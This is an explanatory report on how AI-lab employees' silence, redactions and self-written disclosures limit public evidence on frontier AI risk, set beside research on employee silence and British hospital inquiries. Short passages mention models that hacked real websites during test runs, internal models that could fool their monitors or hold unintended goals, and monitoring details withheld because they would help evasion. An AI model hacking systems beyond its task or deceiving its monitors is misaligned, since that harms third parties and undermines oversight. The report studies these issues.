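# How insider silence distorts the public evidence on frontier AI risk

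## What do outsiders know about safety inside AI labs, and where does it come from?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They build these models, test them for dangerous abilities and decide when to release them, and much of this work is visible only to their own staff. Legislators, journalists, researchers and anyone else who wants to judge the risk must rely on the public evidence base, which consists of company reports, papers, outside tests, incident reports, court records, journalism and statements by staff.

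Staff see much more than outsiders do. They work with models that the company has not released and in some cases never will, such as "Model 2", an internal Anthropic model whose existence became public in August 2026. They also watch unreleased models write the company's code and run its experiments. They see failed tests, broken safeguards and security incidents. In an April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, all of which someone inside had known about first. Staff also hear disputes over whether a model is ready for release, which may leave little on paper. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long commentary on the company's August report, that Anthropic's review of a new model before using it internally consists mostly of discussions among key stakeholders.

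*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It listed safety and security practices and pre-release testing among the subjects outsiders lack information about. Its proposed remedies included company disclosures, third-party evaluations and legal protection for whistleblowers, the last of which treats employees as a source of evidence.

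### The channels of public evidence

Most outsiders first learn about a new model from its system card, in which the lab describes the model's abilities, test results and safeguards at release. The lab chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the text. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic used an internal set of tests to compare the models' hacking skills with those of earlier models. Careful readers can notice when a new card omits a test from the last one, but they can't see tests that the lab has never included in a card.

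The lab also controls when outsiders find out. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If the company had waited until the release, when it published its *Safety overview* of the model, outsiders could not have noticed the delay.

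Safety frameworks are rules that labs set for themselves about which abilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, is one example. Outsiders can easily spot a dropped promise by comparing versions (the July 2026 text was the fifth since February), but it is harder to tell whether the lab kept the promises that remain. Anthropic plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it followed the main procedures, though not whether the results were good. Mowshowitz takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that looked harmless, the lab would change the threshold or find another way around it.

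Research papers give more technical detail, and rival teams can challenge their methods. But the lab's staff decide which experiments to write up. Outsiders can't see the rest, and when only the lab has access to the model, they are unlikely to find the same results themselves.

Outside evaluators get closer to what insiders know. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, examined the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. The evidence was mainly a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic had written that none of them believed the model met the threshold for concern. Five had at first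 given answers that implied more risk, and the company had gone back to them to clarify. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the published statement was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

Nobody could have found that error from the public text. The follow-ups are also a reason to doubt that staff opinion reaches the public accurately, because employees may, as METR pointed out, feel more pressure to sound reassuring in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries.

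METR had access under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic held a general veto over publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review had never appeared. Work on unreleased models can be far less visible. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) allows only the researchers directly involved to know which developer they are working with, and requires them to refer to the project by codename. If nothing from such a project is ever published, outsiders cannot know that it took place.

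The law now requires AI companies to report on certain subjects, but the companies write the reports themselves. Some reports, such as California's quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use of AI models, go to officials in confidence, so only those officials can ask what is missing.

Court records depend less on a lab's willingness to disclose, because in American litigation each side can demand documents from the other and a judge decides what to seal. Even a sealed filing normally appears on the court's public docket, so outsiders know it exists. But somebody has to sue first, the documents cover only the matters in dispute, and a settlement can stop further disclosure.

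Journalists choose their own stories, but to report on events inside a lab they usually need an insider who will talk. Some insiders speak in their own names. *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN article (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026), reported the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher at Anthropic who wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague, publicly agreed that staff hold this fear, and put his own estimate of the risk below 10% over the next decade. The passages CNN quoted contain judgements about danger but no test results or incidents. Nearly 1,400 AI company employees had signed an open letter in July asking for regulation and a slower pace. Insiders who speak publicly decide what to include, within the limits of their contracts and what they dare to say, and readers cannot count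 the colleagues who knew something and kept quiet.

### One risk report and its redactions

A risk report is a lab's periodic account of the dangers its models pose and its defences against them. Anthropic published its second on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

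Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own experts draft each report and other staff comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then give final approval. The company may remove text for reasons that include complying with the law and protecting trade secrets, public safety or personal privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim for a brief justification, which it warns will often be "very high-level".

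A marked redaction shows readers that something is missing, but little about what it is. In the contents list of the February 2026 report, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "Appendix redacted", so even its subject is unknown. The August report includes a review of the document by Claude, Anthropic's model. Mowshowitz inferred from that review that the company had redacted one item in full, apparently in the part on monitoring internal use, and he thought the item might be worse than the failures the company did report. Anthropic could have had a sound reason for the cut, because a detailed public account of a monitoring system also helps anyone who wants to evade it, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

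Unmarked omissions are even harder for outsiders to assess. Mowshowitz was impressed by how many embarrassing failures Anthropic chose to reveal, and he judged the report moderately favourably, on the condition that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

Anthropic's policy requires an external review of redactions only when two conditions are both met. The report must cover a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research, and the redactions must be so extensive that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its leaders or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, decide whether the redactions are that extensive. The Trust may also request a review on its own initiative, but it had not done so for the August report.

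That leaves the staff as a check on redactions. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text, and the people who wrote the policy note that these employees can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. Insiders are therefore best placed to catch a misleading redaction, but the safeguard works only if they speak up.

### What labs disclose about models they use themselves

Outsiders see least of how a lab uses its own models internally. A model that only staff use does not, by default, get the daily scrutiny that customers and independent testers give a released one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that a lab uses for tasks that shape its own research, training or infrastructure, whether or not the public can use it too. If such a model had goals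 its makers did not intend, or if an attacker had tampered with it, it could distort safety research or poison the data used to train later models.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose facts about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For example, labs would say what share of the computing power for running models internally goes to these models, and whether the models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. They would also say whether they have tested if a model can consistently fool its monitors, who has access, and how employees can report incidents. Labs would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. The public would get summaries, and regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive detail.

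Because disclosure can expose trade secrets and security weaknesses, the authors pick out four items to put first:

- the worrying behaviours that the lab monitors for, and its planned response to them
- the ways in which internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones
- the safeguards that apply to internal models
- the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and the method of review

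The information labs volunteer is patchier. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases, and its description of how it monitors internal coding agents. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average, and that it set aside 24 hours for safety tests before wide internal use. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for such reporting, so each lab chooses what to disclose.

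Anthropic's August report, four months later, disclosed more. In the extracts that Mowshowitz discusses, Model 2 could diagnose 62.8% of a set of the company's past technical problems, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, a released model. The extracts also include the sampling rates of the internal monitoring system and an admission that it does not cover all employees. Mowshowitz had to infer that people no longer do most of the code review inside the company.

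Outsiders also have trouble verifying what a lab does report. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check. But they think the incentives to mislead are weak, because published statements form a written record that regulators can use later. This seems right for false statements, which a later document can contradict, but less so for omissions, because nobody can ask why a fact was left out until someone knows about it.

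### Three gaps between what happened and what the public knows

Sometimes nobody inside a lab knows about a safety problem. Anthropic reported in August that filters meant to keep certain harmful transcripts out of its training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models "without anyone noticing" (quoted in Mowshowitz). Better monitoring and outside testing can find such problems, but encouraging staff to speak can't reveal what they don't know. Pressure to publish may even make these problems harder to find, because a lab that must disclose bad findings has a reason not to look for them, a risk that Charnock and colleagues acknowledge.

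In other cases, someone knows about a problem at work and says nothing. Workplace researchers call knowingly holding back such information "employee silence", so an engineer who never spotted a fault is not silent in this sense. They use "voice" to mean raising a problem, concern or idea at work with someone who could act on it.

Unheeded voice is a concern that a person raised within the organisation but that nobody acted on or passed to outsiders. This can happen even when the internal reporting channel is well designed. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and promises to investigate and to update its board every quarter. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it will promptly notify the board and "may" notify the public.

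Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A complaint to a manager can therefore count as whistleblowing without adding to the public evidence.

Two kinds of contract terms limit what staff can tell outsiders. An employee's NDA forbids sharing information that the employer calls confidential. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, even if it reveals no secret, so a former employee could breach it by calling a published safety policy reckless. Anthropic has committed not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, but that commitment does not mention NDAs.

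Insider silence covers what staff keep to themselves and what they report that never leaves the company. Faults that nobody inside has noticed are a separate problem, but outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. It published its own assessment of their severity and released a transcript for others to study. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office, which had led a congressional demand for information, listed questions that the company had not fully answered. These included whether the three incidents were the only ones, and whether anybody inside or outside the company had warned Anthropic that something like this could happen.

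## Why do people who see a problem at work stay silent?

People dislike delivering bad news, a reluctance psychologists have called the "mum effect" since 1970. They are more reluctant when the listener is their boss. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) cites several studies in which subordinates toned down negative information before passing it to their bosses. But this reluctance doesn't explain how a whole company can keep quiet about a problem that many of its staff know about.

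Morrison and Milliken (2000) use "organisational silence" to mean the widespread withholding of information about problems. In *Organizational silence*, they propose that it persists because people share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or useless.

### How a whole organisation goes quiet

Morrison and Milliken explain in *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version for general readers, that the process starts with top managers. These managers may feel a particular need to avoid looking incompetent, so they tend to ignore criticism, call it inaccurate or attack the critic's credibility, especially when the critic is a subordinate. Many also hold unstated beliefs that employees are selfish and untrustworthy, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation.

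Managers who think staff are selfish and ill-informed will see little point in surveying them or involving them in decisions, which also lets the managers avoid bad news. They may assume that anyone who objects to a reorganisation is acting out of self-interest, show annoyance with that person, and ask for feedback only from people likely to agree. Staff who feel shut out become less committed and less trusting, which seems to confirm the managers' view of them.

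In the last step, employees, who often don't know why a manager did something, try to work it out together from limited and second-hand information. If someone voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion, some colleagues may conclude that the dissent was the reason. As the story spreads, people can come to believe that the company punishes critics, whether or not it does. Similarly, a few ignored suggestions can convince staff that managers ignore all suggestions. These beliefs form more easily where colleagues are similar, stay for a long time and have to coordinate their work.

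Top managers who hear no objections may take the silence for agreement. An executive could then tell the public in good faith that nobody at the company has serious concerns.

Researchers have tested parts of Morrison and Milliken's theory, but *Silence in Organizations* (Knoll, 2021), a review of the field, still lists the full sequence as a research gap because later work concentrated on individuals and teams. Morrison and Milliken also expected less silence in fast-moving industries, where firms need new ideas to survive. On that point alone, their theory would predict less silence in AI labs than in an old, stable industry.

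### What 40 employees kept from their bosses

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. The employees worked in fields such as finance, consulting, advertising and pharmaceuticals, and had been in their jobs for four years on average. Each interview lasted 25 to 45 minutes and covered times when the employee had felt unable to raise a concern with someone above them.

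Thirty-four of the 40 people could remember at least one time they had kept quiet about a problem, although about half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up. Some could discuss a particular task or project but not wider problems in the organisation. Fifteen people had kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, and 14 about faulty processes or ideas for improving them. Nine had kept quiet about disagreements with company policies or decisions, eight about concerns over ethics or fairness, and seven about harassment or abuse.

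Most interviewees gave more than one reason:

| Reason for staying silent | Interviewees (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Their own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 13 |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 12 |
| A hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| A feeling that it would make no difference | 10 |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
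| Worry about harming somebody else | 8 |
| A distant or unsupportive supervisor | 8 |

Fear of retaliation, or harm to a person for speaking up, ranked below two milder-sounding fears. Milliken and colleagues suggest that a label like "troublemaker" can matter so much because coworkers then trust the person less, leave them out of discussions and stop cooperating, until the person can no longer do the job well. The researchers call this part of their paper speculative, but one interviewee in finance described almost exactly that sequence.

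The interviews also support the idea that people learn silence from each other. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and also felt uncomfortable raising it. Several had never suffered for speaking up but had watched a boss humiliate someone else.

The interviewees were few, young and inexperienced, all studied business at one university, and were recalling past events. Milliken and colleagues think MBA students like to see themselves as people who speak up, which would make them under-report silence. However, the researchers had told potential volunteers what the study was about, so people with a story to tell may have been keener to take part. The figure of 34 out of 40 shows that silence is a common experience, but it is not a reliable estimate for workers in general and does not measure how many problems each person withheld.

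### Different motives for the same silence

Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos began to distinguish the motives for silence in 2001, while trying to understand harassment and abuse in the Canadian military. In Knoll's account, they described quiescent silence, a state of tension in which someone is afraid to speak, and acquiescent silence, a state of despair in which someone has given up.

Two years later Van Dyne, Ang and Botero distinguished three motives for silence: fear, resignation and the wish to protect others. Silence from fear is now usually called "defensive silence". They called silence to protect others "prosocial silence", as when an employee hides a mistake to save a colleague from embarrassment. Later researchers added that people also stay silent because they feel too unsure of themselves, don't want to get involved, or want to protect an advantage or avoid extra work.

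These motives do not all have the same causes. The website Psych Safety, summarizing a 2023 review by Morrison, describes a study of 33 countries. Employees in countries where people accept hierarchy more readily reported more silence out of resignation or concern for others, but no more out of fear. Deferential staff may therefore keep quiet without feeling threatened.

Some people may hardly make a decision at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, interviewed staff at a large corporation and then used surveys to check how far the results applied elsewhere. They found that people hold "implicit voice theories", which are rules they rarely question about when it is dangerous or improper to raise something at work. A short summary on the blog From the pages, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five, which amount to the following:

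- The boss identifies with the way things are done now and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss.
- Speaking up will have bad consequences for you.

A person who follows these rules may not feel afraid. In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson write that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". They think people learn the rules early in life from parents, teachers and sports coaches. Belief in the rules helped to explain silence even after the researchers accounted for how open managers were and what opportunities staff had to speak.

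Workplaces seem to shape these beliefs too. Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations for *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*. Members of the same team or organisation tended to share the beliefs, which were also related to how open the team's manager was. The data could not show how the beliefs had developed over time. Knoll also cites Kish-Gephart and Detert, who argue that silence can become a habit, so staff who learned to keep quiet under a hostile boss may stay quiet after the boss has left.

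Low status is another cause. In *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, Morrison and See describe three studies they did with Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees across many industries. They concluded that people who feel they have little power relative to others at work are more likely to withhold concerns and suggestions. The effect was significantly weaker when employees saw their supervisor as open to input. Using both methods makes the result more convincing, because an experiment lets researchers control the conditions and the surveys cover people in real jobs.

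The researchers were interested in people's sense of their own power, which can differ from their formal rank. A well-paid specialist may feel powerless next to a chief executive. Powerlessness also fits both main explanations for silence, since a boss can more easily punish or ignore someone with little power.

### Fear or futility?

Employees asked why they kept something back cite futility slightly more often than fear. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26% of respondents had withheld problems or ideas because speaking up seemed pointless, and 20% because they feared personal consequences. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes these figures from an article by the management researcher Ethan Burris and a co-author. They had also found that futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for employees at a large multinational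 to withhold ideas from their direct supervisor.

Detert, Burris and Harrison give almost the same percentages, more than 25% and about 20%. Some Selected Stories' *[HBR Takeaways] Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* reports a sample of 439 full-time employees. Both sets of figures probably come from one survey and should count only once. With a sample of that size, each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the gap between the two percentages is not very reliable.

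The ranking also depends on what counts as fear. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 10 people mentioned futility and 9 mentioned retaliation, but 12 feared being labeled and 11 feared damaging a relationship. A survey question about "consequences" alone may miss some of these people. Detert and colleagues were also describing ordinary problems and suggestions for improvement, so their figures do not show why somebody would hide a serious danger.

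In *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) combined earlier studies to see how two beliefs relate to speaking up (voice) and holding back (silence). Perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something, was more closely related to voice. Psychological safety, a shared belief in a team that members will not be punished or humiliated for raising problems, was more closely related to silence.

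*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Psych Safety's summary of the paper, reports that the analysis covered 162 papers. Psychological safety accounted for 85% of the variation in silence that the analysis could predict, and perceived impact accounted for 11%. For speaking up, perceived impact accounted for 67% and psychological safety for 28%. A six-month study that surveyed people repeatedly found the same pattern.

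Voice and silence have different causes. A person either speaks up or stays silent on any single issue, but can do plenty of both over many issues. An engineer might report a dozen software bugs in a month and never mention serious doubts about a release date. Sherf and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.15 between voice and silence, so differences in one account for about 2% of the differences in the other. A busy internal reporting channel is therefore poor evidence that staff are holding little back.

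Tenney, Coll and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments in which they assigned more than 2,000 participants to groups whose members were either civil or rude. People in the rude groups were less willing to speak up, and the effect was stronger for women than for men. Reduced psychological safety and perceived impact both helped to explain this reluctance. But the experimenters controlled only the rudeness, so the evidence that it caused silence is stronger than the evidence about which feeling was responsible.

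On balance, the evidence supports fear more strongly than futility as a reason people actively withhold information, as long as fear includes fear for one's reputation and relationships. Futility better explains why people contribute little, and it may be the more common reason for silence about routine problems. The two can also reinforce each other, because an employee who expects nothing to change has no reason to accept even a small personal risk.

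### Why silence is hard to measure

Only the person who stayed silent knows what he or she held back, so most studies rely on questionnaires, which ask people to admit something that may embarrass them. An employee who is afraid to tell a manager about a problem may not trust a company survey either. METR had a similar worry about Anthropic's follow-up conversations with staff whose first answers had implied more risk. A survey of current employees also misses anyone who saw a problem and resigned.

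*Mapping the Recent Evidence on Employee Silence* (Peng, 2026) reviewed 93 studies published between 2020 and 2025. It found that 85 were purely quantitative and that the field relied heavily on surveys that question one group of people at one time. These studies consistently link silence with abusive bosses, unfair treatment and stress. If employees who call their boss hostile also report more silence, the boss may have silenced them, but people who keep their grievances to themselves may also come to resent the boss, or a bad year at work may have made all their answers more negative.

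The questionnaires can also include the cause in what they measure. Defensive silence means silence out of fear, so a study that finds fear causes it has partly repeated the definition, as Peng points out. This might also explain some of psychological safety's stronger link to silence, compared with perceived impact, in the work by Sherf and colleagues, if many of the studies they combined measured fear-based silence.

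Researchers can get stronger evidence by surveying the same people over time or by asking more than one source. Kiewitz, Restubog and colleagues (2016) did both in three studies of abusive supervision. Their results supported a chain in which abuse leads to fear, fear leads to defensive silence, and silence leads to later abuse. In the six-month study by Sherf and colleagues, earlier silence did not predict later feelings of safety, which makes it less likely that silence made people feel less safe.

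The University of Virginia's Batten School describes a class exercise, run by James Detert, in which a male actor makes at least three demeaning remarks to a woman in front of a student. About half of the students never respond. Observing silence directly avoids the problem of self-report, but a brief scene with strangers is very different from months of doubt about an employer's product.

### When silence is reasonable

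Most research on silence looks for harm. Peng found that recent studies rarely test whether silence could be neutral or useful, although it can be either. Knoll notes that colleagues could not make decisions efficiently if everybody mentioned everything, and that employees have good reasons to keep some matters private, such as a chronic illness.

Uncertainty can also be a good reason to stay silent. An employee who sees one strange test result may not know whether it reveals a fault in the product, a fault in the test or nothing. Checking before raising an alarm saves colleagues time and protects the credibility of later warnings. But requiring solid data before anyone raises a problem goes too far when the danger is serious and only someone else in the organisation could get the data.

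People may also assume that a colleague has already reported the problem. If ten people saw the same failure and one filed a full report, the other nine have little to add. But all ten can reason this way, and then nobody reports it. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, problems were often common knowledge among staff, but most who knew were usually reluctant to raise them.

### Which information goes missing

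The different causes should hide different kinds of information, though researchers have tested few of these predictions directly.

Fear is likely to suppress mainly news that reflects badly on someone powerful or that others could easily trace to the speaker. SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, notes that employees may especially fear a manager's reaction to ideas that point out problems. Suggestions are therefore likely to reach managers more easily than reports of failure. The interviewees who felt able to discuss their own tasks but not the wider organisation fit this pattern. Managers of such employees would hear about small technical faults but not about doubts over a strategy or a leader's judgement.

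People who have resigned themselves to being ignored probably keep quiet about long-standing problems and their objections to decisions that leaders have already made. They may well have reported these at first and then stopped. Their early complaints could still be in the company's files, but a manager who no longer hears any may believe the problem has gone away.

People who want to protect others will probably stay silent about individual mistakes, particularly those of well-liked colleagues. Formal channels may not reveal these mistakes. According to Psych Safety's summary of Morrison's 2023 review, employees with better access to channels such as suggestion boxes used them to share helpful ideas but were selective about raising anything that might disturb group harmony.

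An unwritten rule that staff must bring data and solutions when they raise a problem probably delays early warnings, which rarely come with either. Junior staff who feel powerless probably keep quiet about what they know, including details of daily work that their managers never see. If everyone assumes that somebody else has spoken, even a widely known problem can go unreported.

In most of these cases, bad news is more likely than good news to go unreported. But some of the unreported warnings would have been false alarms, especially those that people held back because they were unsure.

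## What did hospital inquiries find when staff concerns went unheard?

Surveys of employee silence depend on what people will admit, but the chair of a public inquiry can usually demand emails, minutes and sworn testimony. Several British inquiries have reconstructed what hospital staff knew about a danger to patients while the public still trusted the hospital.

In England, organisations called trusts run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. A trust's board combines executives, who manage the hospitals, with part-time non-executive directors, who are supposed to question them. Inspectors, currently from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), visit trusts and publish ratings. The inspectors depend heavily on what the trust shows them, as outsiders who want to judge an AI lab depend on what the lab shows them.

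### Bristol Royal Infirmary

In July 2001, Ian Kennedy, a professor of medical law, published *Learning from Bristol*, the report of an inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. The inquiry estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died after open-heart surgery there from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit.

Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who arrived in 1988, soon became worried about the number of deaths. In 1990 he wrote to John Roylance, the hospital's most senior manager. He later compiled death rates with a colleague and showed them to senior doctors. Roylance believed that doctors, not managers, should judge clinical results. But one of the two surgeons, James Wisheart, was also the trust's medical director for part of this period, so a complaint made through the normal chain could end up with the surgeon it was about.

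The health department had made Bristol a specialist centre for heart surgery on infants in 1984. Kennedy found that several national bodies each assumed another was checking the results, and that nobody was. A national database held figures on hospital deaths, but officials did not use it to compare hospitals. A magazine reported the concerns in 1992, yet parents kept agreeing to operations without knowing how the unit compared with others.

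In January 1995 several colleagues objected to a planned operation on a small boy, Joshua Loveday. The surgeon went ahead and Joshua died. The trust then asked two outside experts to review the unit, the press took up the story, parents campaigned for an inquiry, and Bolsin moved to Australia.

Bolsin spoke up repeatedly for about five years, but he was unusual. Kennedy described a hospital where a few people held too much power and staff found it hard to raise concerns openly.

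### Mid Staffordshire

In 2013 Robert Francis, a barrister, reported on the public inquiry into Stafford Hospital, where many patients had gone without food, water or help to reach the toilet between 2005 and 2009. During those years, official bodies approved the trust that ran the hospital. The Healthcare Commission, which then inspected hospitals, based its annual ratings largely on trusts' own declarations that they met its standards.

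In February 2008 a second regulator, Monitor, made Mid Staffordshire a "foundation trust", a more independent status meant for well-run organisations. Monitor focused on finances and governance, and relied on the Commission for assurance about care. Commission staff were already examining the trust's worrying death rates, and the Commission announced a full investigation the next month. Francis criticised the regulators for sharing information poorly.

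People closer to the wards had been giving a very different account. In January 2007, reviewers from the Royal College of Surgeons called the surgical department dysfunctional. That October, Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, reported that senior nurses were telling staff to falsify waiting times so the department would appear to meet its four-hour target. Colleagues threatened her. Julie Bailey, whose mother died at the hospital in November, founded a campaign group of patients and relatives.

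The trust's managers also had a statistical warning in April 2007, when Dr Foster, a health data company, published figures showing a high death rate at the hospital. They blamed the way the hospital recorded diagnoses. Poor records can distort such figures, so they could have been right, but the explanation also let them put off asking whether care was bad.

Outsiders did not hear the nurses' complaints, and they were also misled by false waiting times in the official statistics.

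The Healthcare Commission published its findings in March 2009. Francis later concluded that the board had not listened enough to patients or staff. He also found that many staff had come to tolerate poor care and that many consultants (senior doctors) had kept out of disputes with management. He later led the Freedom to Speak Up review, which prompted NHS trusts to appoint guardians for staff with concerns.

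### The Countess of Chester Hospital

In 2023 a jury convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse on the hospital's neonatal unit, on seven counts of murder and seven of attempted murder. It acquitted her on two other counts and could not agree on six more, according to the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript Opening Statements 10 September 2024* (2024). A second jury convicted her of another attempted murder in 2024, and judges have rejected her appeals.

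Letby's convictions still stand but are under serious challenge. The Justice Gap's *'In summary, ladies and gentlemen, we did not find any murders.'* reports that an international panel of medical experts found no evidence of murder and attributed the deaths to causes such as misdiagnosis and poor care. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the appeal court, is considering hers. In November 2026 her lawyers asked for an urgent review over concerns about a prosecution expert and alleged failures to disclose evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026). On 6 December One News Page's *Police probe part of Lucy Letby investigation* (2026) reported a request for the Metropolitan Police to examine one "specific aspect" of the original investigation.

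Lady Justice Thirlwall published her inquiry's report on 15 September 2026. She did not examine whether Letby's convictions were right. One parliamentary critic, quoted by Westminster Brief, had objected beforehand that every question in her terms of reference assumed Letby's guilt. According to Patient Safety Learning, Thirlwall said on the last day of hearings that she would report a total failure of safeguarding whatever the Commission decided.

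Much of what she found about the hospital does not depend on the verdicts. Deaths on the unit rose in 2015 and 2016, and senior doctors came to suspect that a colleague was harming babies. Those facts warranted a prompt outside investigation, whether the rise was due to crime, poor care or chance.

#### From the ward to the board

In the *Written Closing submission of Family Group 1* (2025) to the Thirlwall Inquiry, lawyers for one group of families said the consultants first suspected Letby in late June or early July 2015. The lawyers argued that the consultants and the unit's managers should have called the police then. They also said the doctors failed for many months to take their suspicions to the executives, and did not use the hospital's systems for reporting and investigating incidents.

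This is one side's case, but it matters because staff had to enter a risk before it could reach the top through the formal route. Each ward and each division kept a risk register. A risk that scored above 16 went to a senior level and onto the executives' register, as counsel explained in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript Opening Statements 11 September 2024* (2024). A suspicion that doctors discussed only among themselves would not have been scored.

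The board knew of the consultants' concerns about Letby by the time it held an extraordinary meeting in July 2016. Ham (2026) writes in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* that the board appears to have accepted the executives' plan, which did not involve the police. One non-executive director objected that Letby could put patients at risk even under supervision, and he took this up directly with the nursing director. Other board members seem to have sided with the chair. Ham, who has served on NHS boards, notes that non-executives typically work three or four days a month and rely on executives for information.

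Sian Williams, then deputy director of nursing, had reached the same view as the doctors. She analysed staff rotas after a series of deaths, and the inquiry heard that hospital chiefs ignored her plea to call the police (Pilling, 2024, *Hospital chiefs ignored police plea by top nurse ‘spooked’ by Letby*).

The executives asked the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health to review the unit, and the trust published a redacted version of the College's report in February 2017. According to the minutes, Tony Chambers, then the chief executive, told the board that month that a separate review of the babies' cases "did not identify a single causal factor or raise concerns regarding unnatural causes". The medical director said the trust had done the reviews the College recommended. The consultants called that claim incorrect and misleading.

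By then Letby had successfully raised a grievance involving the doctors and was exploring a return to clinical work, and Chambers asked the consultants to attend mediation with her, Patient Safety Learning reports. On 28 April 2017 senior paediatricians met the chair of a panel that reviews child deaths, with a police chief superintendent present. The executives first met the police on 5 May, almost two years after the consultants first became suspicious.

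#### What the inspectors and parents knew

The CQC inspected the hospital in February 2016 and rated it "good" that June. The health secretary, Yvette Cooper, summarised Thirlwall's criticism that the inspectors had failed to consider the data and ask the right questions in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026). Thirlwall also found that the Royal College should have recognised at once that it was a matter for the police.

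Parents learned only in 2018 that someone might have deliberately harmed their babies. Until then, the trust had not kept them informed about its investigations and had shared information with outside experts without the parents' consent. Thirlwall called it "reprehensible" to keep parents uninformed for years. This criticism would hold even if a court quashed every conviction, because parents were entitled to know that doctors considered the deaths suspicious.

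Thirlwall concluded that two newborn twins would not have died, and five other babies would have escaped harm, if the hospital had removed Letby sooner, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Ministers vow sweeping NHS changes after ‘devastating’ report on Lucy Letby hospital* (2026). Those numbers hold only if Letby's convictions are sound.

#### Were the managers right to want more evidence?

Saying that managers "ignored" the consultants understates the managers' defence. The College's reviewers heard that Letby was capable and committed and that nursing colleagues thought highly of her. According to Private Eye, the consultants told the reviewers that the allegation rested on her being on shift at each death and on a "gut feeling". An executive could reasonably worry about ruining an innocent nurse's career.

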